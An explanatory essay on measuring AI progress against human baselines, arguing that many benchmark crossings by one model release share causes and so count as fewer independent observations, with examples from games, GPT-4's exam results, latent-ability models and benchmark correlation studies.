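# Why many human baselines passed by one AI model are not many independent observations

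## What a crossing is and what the independence objection says

Researchers often track progress in artificial intelligence by giving AI systems and people the same test and noting when the systems score higher. Such a test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of questions, problems or games with a rule for scoring them. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on that test, such as novices, typical adults or experts. A crossing is the first time an AI system scores above a given human baseline, and researchers date it by the system's release or publication. Traversal time is how long AI takes to go from a low human level to a high one on one task, and it means little unless both levels are stated. People collect these dates and durations to estimate how fast AI moves through the range of human ability and whether it is speeding up. How well a collection supports the estimate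 depends on how many of its entries are separate pieces of evidence, and a single modern model can supply dozens of entries on one day.

### One Go program, one language model

Go is a well-documented old case. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, written for the research group AI Impacts, dates the first Go program to 1968. By 1987 programs were playing better than human beginners, though this rests on informed guesses, since early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. A three-game match does not settle who is stronger overall, so Grace adds that in October a newer AlphaGo beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win just over 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should beat him more than half the time. On that reasoning,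 Go programs became superhuman in 2017, and the progress from beginner level took more than 30 years.

AlphaGo was a single-task system, meaning its makers built and trained it for one task. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) notes that DeepMind used a separate system for classic Atari games. The company made another, AlphaStar, for the strategy game StarCraft. A system like AlphaGo can add one crossing to a list, or a few if the list has several baselines for the same game.

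A general-purpose model is one trained model that people test on many different tasks, and today's large language models are the main example. A release is one such model made public on one date with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 along with its marks on dozens of school and professional exams, could appear many times in a list of milestones. The number of entries depends partly on how the list's compiler counts. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay since revised, counts recent models' scores of about 90% as expert level in each domain. A compiler could enter that as one crossing or as 57.

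The choice of people also matters. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes the point that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on who took it. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human scores on the hardest subset of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. One group of experts scored 81.2%, another group of experts scored 69.7%, and highly skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%. A model that scores 75% has therefore crossed the lower expert baseline but not the higher one.

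### The older record

AI Impacts (2020) published traversal times for five tasks. The table adds diabetic retinopathy, which the group had covered two years earlier. Doctors diagnose this eye disease from photographs of the back of the eye.

| Task | Low level | High level | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the highest human rating, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | beginner, about 1956 | close to the world champion, 1994 | about 38 years, at least 33 |
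| Go | beginner, before 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below expert, 1996 | slightly above expert, 2016 | 20 years by these dates |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | untrained human, 2012 | trained human, 2015 | 3 years |

Some of these end points are better supported than others. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses Elo ratings, which rise with wins against strong opponents. The low end is a machine rated about 800 in 1957, taken from a chart that gives no source. The high end is the program Rybka, which reached 2902 in 2006, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The page does not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Using that date would have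 shortened the traversal to 40 years.

The draughts dates are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner-level play partly from a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when the company demonstrated its draughts program to shareholders. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley. It won its title in 1994 after they drew six games and Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer.

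Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, gives a crossing time of about 21 years, one more than its dates imply. Its summary table labels the end point "superhuman", but the text supports only a high professional level, since AlphaStar had beaten a player who came 13th in that year's championship circuit. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives about ten years, but the algorithms that mark the start and end date from 1996 and late 2016, about 20 years apart. The range of ability crossed is also much narrower than in the games, since the 1996 algorithm already caught 88.4% of cases, against an average of 82% for ophthalmologists, and fell short only by raising too many false alarms.

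The fast crossing was on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The untrained baseline in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) is 81%, the median rate at which five AI Impacts staff and friends included the right label among their five guesses. The trained baseline is the 5.1% error rate of one annotator who had studied the categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that took up a question posed by AI Impacts, treats the same 5.1% as the *average* human level. It sets the superhuman mark at half that error rate, and dates the crossing from beginner to superhuman from 2013 to 2017. By either account, single-task systems crossed the human range in three or four years, so fast crossings are not limited to general-purpose models.

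Moving the low end can change a result far more than that. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) quotes an earlier description of the same history of Go, in which programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to defeating the champion Lee Sedol in six months. Both that figure and Grace's 30 years are defensible because they measure different stretches of the scale.

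### Slow then, fast now

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, considered how long AI would take to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of an Einstein. Chess programs had taken about four decades to get from beginner level to Kasparov's, and backgammon programs about two. Grace reasoned that if narrow systems generally cross the human range slowly, general AI will probably also take some time to get from doing minimum-wage work competently to doing AI research competently. Combining many narrow skills, each crossing the range gradually and at its own time, should not make overall performance change much faster. Grace also saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one.

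Grace hedged this, allowing that board games might all be exceptions and that general AI might rely more than chess had on better algorithms or more data. A rough calculation also pointed the other way, since doubling the hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, while doubling brain size might be worth around 300 points in people. But the phrase about different times has held up worst, because a general-purpose model can pass human baselines in many skills on the same day.

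Lists of recent crossings now support the opposite conclusion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects several. When GPQA appeared in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%; within roughly a year, models had passed the experts. Google DeepMind's systems went from silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 to gold in 2025. An AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of a set of difficult published medical cases on which 21 physicians, working without search engines or advice from colleagues, averaged 20%. Margondai and colleagues conclude from this record that the interval from well below expert level to expert level or better has "repeatedly been on the order of one to two years".

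The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also includes a chart showing models going quickly from poor scores to beating human subjects on some recent benchmarks. It cautions that early results in the chart came from models that were not general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that leading models exceed PhD-level experts on the hardest GPQA questions.

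The crossings are real, but the figure of one to two years has weaker support than the list suggests. Of the three results above, only GPQA has a dated score well below the human mark and another above it. The medal result starts at silver, which is already high in the human range, and the diagnosis result has no earlier AI score for comparison. Margondai and colleagues do discount their evidence to account for leaked test questions, faulty answer keys and companies grading their own products. Those corrections apply to each crossing separately, while the independence objection is about adding the crossings up.

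### The objection

Two observations are independent if learning one doesn't help predict the other. Suppose a surveyor wants to know how far the people of a town live from a bus stop, and asks two residents how many minutes they walk to it. The second answer adds information if the two live in different districts, but if they share a house, the surveyor could have predicted it from the first. Independence also depends on the question. If the surveyor asked the same housemates for their shoe sizes, their answers would be much closer to independent.

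Applied to AI, the objection runs as follows.

1. An estimate of AI's speed based on a list of crossings usually treats each one as a separate draw and gives each the same weight.
2. Crossings by one release share a cause. The same training run and the same weights produced all of them, and they all carry the same date.
3. Once a few of that release's results are known, the rest are partly predictable. The list therefore holds less information than its length suggests.
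4. Under equal weighting, a release that crosses forty baselines counts forty times, while a chess engine counts once. One release can dominate the estimate.

The objection depends mostly on step 2. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* supports this step by noting that a model's general capability correlates closely with its release date and training compute, so models released far apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Traversal times can be even more dependent, because release dates may fix both the start and the end of a traversal. In *Keep the Future Human*, GPQA performance goes from near-random guessing with GPT-4 to expert level with o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. If the same two models mark the low and high ends on ten other tests, all eleven traversal times will equal the gap between those two models' release dates, so their agreement won't amount to eleven independent observations.

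*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may amount to "something like 3 data points, not 20". The 3 is a guess. Steps 1 to 4 establish only that shared causes push the true number below 20. The objection is about how much evidence a batch of crossings provides on whether AI now crosses the human range quickly, not about whether it does.

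Counting dependent crossings as independent does two kinds of harm, which can occur separately. One is false precision. Suppose the surveyor in the town has eight answers: three from people who live alone, each five minutes from a bus stop, and five from a family whose house is 25 minutes away. A margin of error calculated for eight separate homes will be too narrow because the surveyor has reached only four, even if the average happens to be exactly right. Similarly, thirty crossings by one release can make an estimate of AI's speed look as secure as if thirty unrelated systems had confirmed it.

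Counting by person also shifts the average. The average walk in the survey is 17.5 minutes when counted by person and 10 when counted by house. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the residents who answered and the second describes their homes, so it is a mistake to use one to answer a question about the other. They differ here because the largest household also lives farthest out. If household size were unrelated to distance, counting by person would not consistently raise or lower the average, but the false precision would remain.

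In lists of AI milestones, recent general-purpose models tend to contribute many entries each, usually with short traversal times, while the chess, draughts and Go programs contribute one each, with long traversal times. Pooling, which means putting different kinds of crossings into one dataset and giving each crossing equal weight, therefore pulls the average towards the recent models. Widening the margin of error corrects the false precision but doesn't change the average. Weighting each release equally does change it, but the average still rests on the same small number of releases.

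## How one model release produces many crossings

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* listed the model's results on 34 exams beside those of the preceding model, GPT-3.5. For 26 of the exams, the report gives a percentile, the share of human test-takers who did worse than the model. Percentiles make it possible to use the same human baseline for very different exams, and the count below uses the median test-taker, at the 50th percentile.

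### Six to ten crossings in one table

| Position relative to the median test-taker | Exams | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 below, GPT-4 above | bar exam, LSAT (law school admission), GRE Quantitative, US biology olympiad semifinal, AP Chemistry, AP Macroeconomics | 6 |
| One model's range includes the median | AP Calculus BC, AP Physics 2, AP Statistics, AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 4 |
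| GPT-3.5 already above | SAT Reading & Writing, SAT Math, GRE Verbal, GRE Writing, AP Art History, AP Biology, AP Environmental Science, AP Microeconomics, AP Psychology, AP US Government, AP US History, AP World History | 12 |
| GPT-4 not shown above | Codeforces (programming contests), AP English Language, AP English Literature, AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 4 |

The second row exists because some exams have coarse marks. The AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, have only five marks, so each mark covers a range of percentiles. GPT-4's 4 in calculus puts it somewhere from the 43rd to the 59th percentile, a range that includes the median. In physics and statistics, GPT-4 was clearly above the median, but GPT-3.5 may have been above it already. The release therefore made between six and ten crossings on this table. Even six is too many if another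 company's model had passed any of the same baselines earlier, and the exam table covers only OpenAI's models.

The number of crossings also depends on the baseline. At the 80th percentile there are seven clear crossings: the bar exam, the LSAT, SAT Math, GRE Verbal, the biology olympiad, AP Macroeconomics and AP Statistics. A compiler who used both baselines would get 13 entries from nine exams, all with the same date.

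GPT-4's results were uneven. It reached the 99th percentile in the biology olympiad but stayed below the 5th on Codeforces. It got the same marks as GPT-3.5 on the two AP English exams. On the AMC 10 it scored 30 points out of 150, compared with 36 for GPT-3.5.

The bar exam is the best-known entry and one of the least secure. OpenAI put GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 at around the 90th percentile. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found that this figure fits charts for the February exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and they score lower than the July group. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it is at the 48th percentile according to the paper's abstract and the 45th according to its results section.

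So GPT-4 crossed the median of all candidates but not that of those who qualified as lawyers, and on Martínez's figures it did not reach the 80th percentile of any of these groups. Its rank also differed between the two halves of the exam. Among first-time candidates, it was at about the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice questions and the 42nd on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original testers had graded the essays.

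### What the exam results share

OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these exams, so a single training effort produced both the law and chemistry results. If OpenAI had built a separate system for each exam, one could have failed while the other succeeded.

Most of the shared ability seems to come from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then adjusts the model, in GPT-4's case using people's judgments of its answers. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after this adjustment. That result is for one model from 2023, and a company that put more work into post-training could raise many scores at that stage instead. Those gains would still share a cause.

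The amount of computation used in training is another shared cause. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, from models trained with at most one thousandth of it. If performance rises that regularly with computation, a company that pays for a much larger training run can expect gains on many tests at once. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of HumanEval problems.

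The model's scores on all the tests also depend on one body of training data, including any test questions that leaked into it. A minority of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had also been included by accident, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. An undetected leak could raise several scores at once, and someone compiling the results would see several separate successes.

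The testers' choices can also affect many scores at once. OpenAI wrote one kind of prompt for multiple-choice questions and another for free-response questions, and tuned its procedure on a separate set of exams. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* explains that such decisions can change the results. Without pictures, GPT-4's AMC 12 score fell from 60 to 48, which is below the human median, while its AMC 10 score rose from 30 to 36. Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. A team that adopts a better prompt for all its tests may push several scores past human baselines without any change to the model.

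### One number for ability

A simple formula shows how a common cause turns into simultaneous crossings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each model a single number for ability and use it to predict the model's score on any benchmark:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

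- C_m is the ability of model m. It is a latent ability, meaning that nobody observes it directly and researchers infer it from scores on many tests.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as ability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. It is lower when the questions vary more in difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. Its S-shaped curve turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

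A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can both have Elo ratings.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the researchers had to choose a zero point and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60, which implies a WinoGrande score of 83%, compared with the 87.5% OpenAI had reported.

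The formula also gives the ability a model needs to match people. Let H_b be the human score on benchmark b, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with ability C has that expected score when

σ(α_b(C − D_b)) = H_b.

Writing out σ and rearranging gives

e^(α_b(C − D_b)) = H_b/(1 − H_b).

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and solving for C gives the threshold:

C = D_b + ln(H_b/(1 − H_b))/α_b.

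If people score 50%, the logarithm is zero and the threshold equals the benchmark's difficulty. A higher human score raises the threshold, and does so more when the slope is shallow. (On a multiple-choice test where guessing earns a fraction g of the marks, the formula needs a floor at g, and (H_b − g)/(1 − H_b) takes the place of H_b/(1 − H_b).)

Suppose the best model so far has an ability of 1.6 and a company releases one with 2.1. The table applies the threshold formula to five invented tests.

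| Invented test | Difficulty | Slope | Human score | Ability needed | When AI crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1.8 | 1.5 | 35% | 1.39 | before this release |
| Law | 1.5 | 2 | 60% | 1.70 | with this release |
| Reading | 1.2 | 2 | 80% | 1.89 | with this release |
| Chemistry | 1.9 | 4 | 50% | 1.90 | with this release |
| Proofs | 2.0 | 3 | 90% | 2.73 | later |

On the law test, the expected score rises from 55% to 77%, passing the human baseline of 60%. The reading test is much easier than the chemistry test, but matching the human baseline takes almost the same ability on both because people do so well on the reading test. In general, a jump in ability from C_1 to C_2 crosses every baseline whose threshold lies between the two, all on the day of the release.

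If the formula held exactly, the three crossings would show only that the new model's ability is above 1.90, and the failure on proofs would show only that it is below 2.73. Thirty more tests with thresholds between 1.6 and 1.9 would add thirty crossings but would not narrow this range.

C_1 has to be the ability of the best earlier model from any company, not just the developer's own previous model. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a jump of 1.05. But they put two models released before GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, at 2.51. By these estimates, GPT-5 could make first crossings only where the threshold lay between 2.51 and 2.65. The paper estimates that the leading models improve by 0.55 units a year, so that gap is about three months of progress. Comparing GPT-5 only with GPT-4 would wrongly count many baselines that other models had already passed.

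Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model, and some of their prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills. A model can therefore miss a human baseline that its general ability suggests it should pass, or pass one earlier than expected.

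An uneven profile is consistent with a single ability. GPT-4's poor result on Codeforces fits the formula if the threshold there is high. Its six-point drop on the AMC 10 does not fit, because a rise in C can never reduce an expected score, though the drop may be chance. The unchanged AP English marks are harder to interpret, because a modest improvement might not show on a scale with only five marks.

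### Dates that move in steps

Crossings would also bunch together if the skills were unrelated, because outsiders can date a crossing only when a company publishes something. Suppose forty unrelated skills improve separately inside one company and pass their human baselines at scattered times over a year. If the company releases a model every six months, the recorded crossings will fall on two dates, with about twenty on each. If it releases one every month, they will fall on twelve dates, with three or four on each.

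Crossings that fall on different dates can also depend on each other. Suppose one ability drives all forty scores and rises smoothly, and the company releases a slightly better model every day. The forty crossings could then fall on forty different dates, but anything that sped up the rise in ability would bring all of them forward.

The dates of crossings are therefore poor evidence of whether they reflect a shared ability or are independent. A better test is whether models that are unusually strong on one test are also strong on others, and researchers have mostly found that they are. In real releases, a model's many skills improve together during training, and the public then sees the whole improvement on one day.

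Model releases are unevenly spaced. A table of commercial releases in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) includes GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. The table omits some models, such as GPT-5.1, which came out between the first two. After 11 December it lists no model from any company until 5 February, and then four in 15 days. Someone who dated crossings using only the listed models would find none for eight weeks and then perhaps a great many.

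An error of a few months hardly matters for the 49 years that chess programs took, but it matters a good deal when a traversal takes one year. If releases come four months apart, the first model past a mark may have appeared up to four months after the developer could have passed it. This uncertainty applies to both ends of a traversal, so a measured 12 months could mean anything between 8 and 16. Every traversal that starts and ends with the same two models has the same rounding error, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

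*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers 288 models from 25 organisations, finds that releases became markedly more frequent from the second quarter of 2024. More frequent releases can split one large batch of crossings into several smaller ones. A list of crossings then has more dates, even though the underlying ability may have risen just as it would have with fewer releases.

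### What companies choose to report

A crossing becomes public only if someone runs the test and publishes the score, and on launch day that is usually the developer. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 appeared in the announcements of only one developer and 89 in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in the announcements of fewer than half of the models.

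Baack and colleagues describe the benchmarks that companies highlight as a curated subset, unlikely to match everything a company tests internally. Their study leaves out model cards, the technical documents that often contain further results, so it measures what companies advertise more than what they disclose. But a list of crossings compiled from announcements reflects the companies' choices. If a company tests its model on sixty benchmarks and advertises the twenty best results, the list will contain a batch of successes without the failures that would show how uneven the model is. OpenAI's 2023 exam table was more informative because it included poor results on Codeforces and the AMC 10.

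For the 89 benchmarks that appeared only once, a compiler has no earlier score to show whether an older model could have passed the human baseline first. A compiler who records the launch as the crossing will attribute too many crossings to the new model, and may date some of them too late.

Companies also change the tests they report. In 2025, 28.1% of the benchmarks developers highlighted had been published that year. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which the strongest models had largely mastered. The paper often treats such gaps as deliberate choices, but notes that cost or marketing can also be the reason. Replacing mastered tests with harder ones is sensible, since a test on which every model scores above 90% does little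 to show which is better. It also means each launch can bring new human baselines for the model to pass.

Some of the tests overlap. MMMLU, one of the fifteen most popular benchmarks in the study, is a translation of MMLU's questions. Baack and colleagues also class ten of the fifteen as testing mathematics at least in part. A new model that is better at mathematics may therefore cross the human baselines on several of these benchmarks at once, and those entries will look like different abilities if the compiler goes by the benchmarks' names.

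### One model and 372 open problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger batch of results from one unreleased model, in mathematics. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of them. According to OpenAI, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The same release can be counted as 722 papers, 372 problems, about 234 full solutions or one model.

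Open problems have no human baseline, because nobody had solved them and so no group of people has a score on them. They also have no low human level from which to measure a traversal time. Adding the 372 results to a list of crossings would mix two kinds of achievement, and those results would far outnumber the six traversals that AI Impacts measured.

The release is still useful for studying dependence because the common causes of its results are unusually visible. The same model produced all the results. Almost all came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top consumer service. An important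 result on prime numbers did not come from the standard procedure.

The dates are coarse here too. Two of the manuscripts have 18 September and 30 September in their file names, but OpenAI published both on 6 October. However, the company disclosed how many problems it had tried, which launch announcements seldom do for benchmarks. The model solved or made some progress on about 9% of them. A reader who knows only of the 372 successes could easily overestimate the model's chance of solving the next problem.

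The papers also depend on one another, unlike exam results. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after publication, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. An estimate of how often the model makes mistakes should therefore count the three withdrawals as one mistake.

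Successes can depend on each other in the same way. One paper settles whether any procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate it too. GPT-4's exam scores are not linked this way. If the graders were too generous with its bar exam essays, its LSAT score would be unaffected.

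## How closely benchmark scores move together

If one ability accounts for most of a model's results, models that do well on one test should do well on others. Researchers check this by correlating many models' scores on pairs of tests. Correlations run from −1 to +1. Near +1, the models that do best on one test also do best on the other. Near 0, a model's score on one test barely helps predict its score on the other. Below 0, models that are strong on one test tend to be weak on the other. Many studies use rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so the difficulty of each test doesn't affect it.

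### Pairs of tests

Epoch AI puts the median rank correlation between benchmarks at 0.73. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its description of the method, and the page doesn't make clear which is right. The 0.79 and 0.68 are also swapped in the description of the method. The order given here is almost certainly the intended one, because Epoch AI reports in the summary that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

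Some of these pairs have very little data behind them, since Epoch AI required only five models in common. If two tests ranked five models at random, their rank correlation would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found the same average correlation, 0.73, with far more models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All 66 correlations among their 12 tests were positive. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

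Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. Scores on a set of questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on a set about medicine and health. But the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics test, so the names of tests are a poor guide to how closely their scores will agree. Ilić and Gignac point out that long tests correlate more strongly because chance affects them less. The average correlation among their six shortest tests was 0.63.

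In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found an average correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks of quite different kinds among 26 chat models. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

### One large factor

Researchers summarise a set of correlations by calculating how much of the variation in scores a single number per model could account for. That number can be a principal component, which is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. It can also be a factor, which is similar, except that factor analysis first sets aside the variation peculiar to each test, such as noise. Ilić and Gignac's largest factor accounts for 66% of all the variation in their scores.

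Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult language tasks. The rank correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64, ranging from 0.11 for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars to 0.93 for two tasks that involve recalling details from lists. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and another explained 16%. The 72% excludes variation unique to each task, so it is not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66%.

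The finding of one dominant factor also depends on assuming that scores rise in a straight line with ability. When Kearns assumed an S-shaped curve instead, he found three factors, which explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. The same scores can therefore be consistent with one ability or several, depending on the assumed curve.

### Effective dimensionality

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses a single number, effective dimensionality (ED), to measure how many separate signals a set of scores carries. The calculation has four steps.

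1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and enter 1 if the model passes the task and 0 if it fails.
2. Centre the table by subtracting each row's average from every entry in that row. This removes the difference between easy and hard tasks and leaves only the differences between models.
3. Break the centred table into patterns that are uncorrelated with one another. Each pattern gives one number to every task and one to every model, and the patterns add up to the whole table. The size of pattern i is its singular value, σ_i, and σ_i² is proportional to the variation it accounts for.
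4. Combine the sizes:

ED = (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴

Suppose four models attempt two tasks. Models 1 and 2 pass the first task, while models 1 and 3 pass the second. The average of each row is ½, so the centred rows are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). These rows are uncorrelated and equally large, with σ² = 1 for each pattern, so

ED = (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2.

If models 1 and 2 had passed both tasks, the two rows would be identical. There would be one pattern, with σ² = 2, and ED would be 2²/2² = 1. In between, suppose that one pattern dominates, with σ² = 9 against 1 for the other. Then

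ED = (9 + 1)² / (9² + 1²) = 100/82 ≈ 1.22.

The same formula works for average scores on whole benchmarks. If k benchmarks have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation r, it simplifies to

ED = k / (1 + (k − 1)r²).

With r = 0.73, six benchmarks give an ED of 1.64 and 38 give 1.83. Adding more benchmarks would never raise ED to 1.9. By this measure, a longer list of similar tests provides hardly any more information about how models differ.

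Sha and Zhao applied ED to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks: BBH, GPQA, MATH (competition mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions), MuSR (reasoning through written stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The six scores had an ED of 1.7. The rank correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro was 0.96, higher than the correlation between the two American maths exams. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which correlated least with the others, changed it by 0.30.

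Within MMLU-Pro, the 14 subjects had an ED of only 1.1, and mathematics and physics scores correlated at 0.99. Counting a model's results in these subjects as 14 crossings would therefore mean recording nearly the same information 14 times, at least about how the model compares with other models.

Sha and Zhao warn against reading ED as a literal count of abilities. They describe it as an upper bound that holds only for the models tested and is useful for spotting redundant tests. With pass/fail data, ED tends to be about twice as high as it should be. The coding benchmark BigCodeBench has an ED of 29, but only eight or nine of its patterns are stronger than chance would produce, and only two or three reappear reliably with different models. ED can also be too low when there are very few scores. It cannot exceed 6 for the leaderboard's six scores, and it was 4.5 when Sha and Zhao used 43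 finer scores for 188 of the models.

ED also varies with the strength of the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and recalculated ED for groups of 500 neighbouring models. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. First crossings come from the strongest models of their time, so 2.52 is more relevant than the 1.7 for the whole leaderboard. It is still an imperfect guide because the leaderboard covered only open models and closed in March 2025.

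### Evidence for more than one dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores after removing the largest component, which explains about half of the variation. The next component is only borderline statistically significant, but it has a recognisable meaning. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model does tasks on a computer, such as OSWorld, and negative weight to some vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

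The essay gives two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In what it calls the "deep" case, models have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

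The difference affects whether two crossings should count as separate observations. In the deep case, a model that passes the human baseline in law is likely to pass the one in chemistry too. In the contingent case, the company also had to choose to work on chemistry. Even then, the two crossings would not be fully independent, because the company's budget and release date affect both.

An earlier paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), found one large component and a few smaller ones in the scores of 77 models that had only been pre-trained. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

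*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a more recent test, gave mixed results. It used scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The main analysis covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning effort setting. The average rank correlation was 0.79. A standard rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce, kept only one factor.

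Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, an average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors therefore added some information, though their advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which did worse overall. A single number predicts most of the variation in a model's results, and the rest may come from separate skills, training choices or noise.

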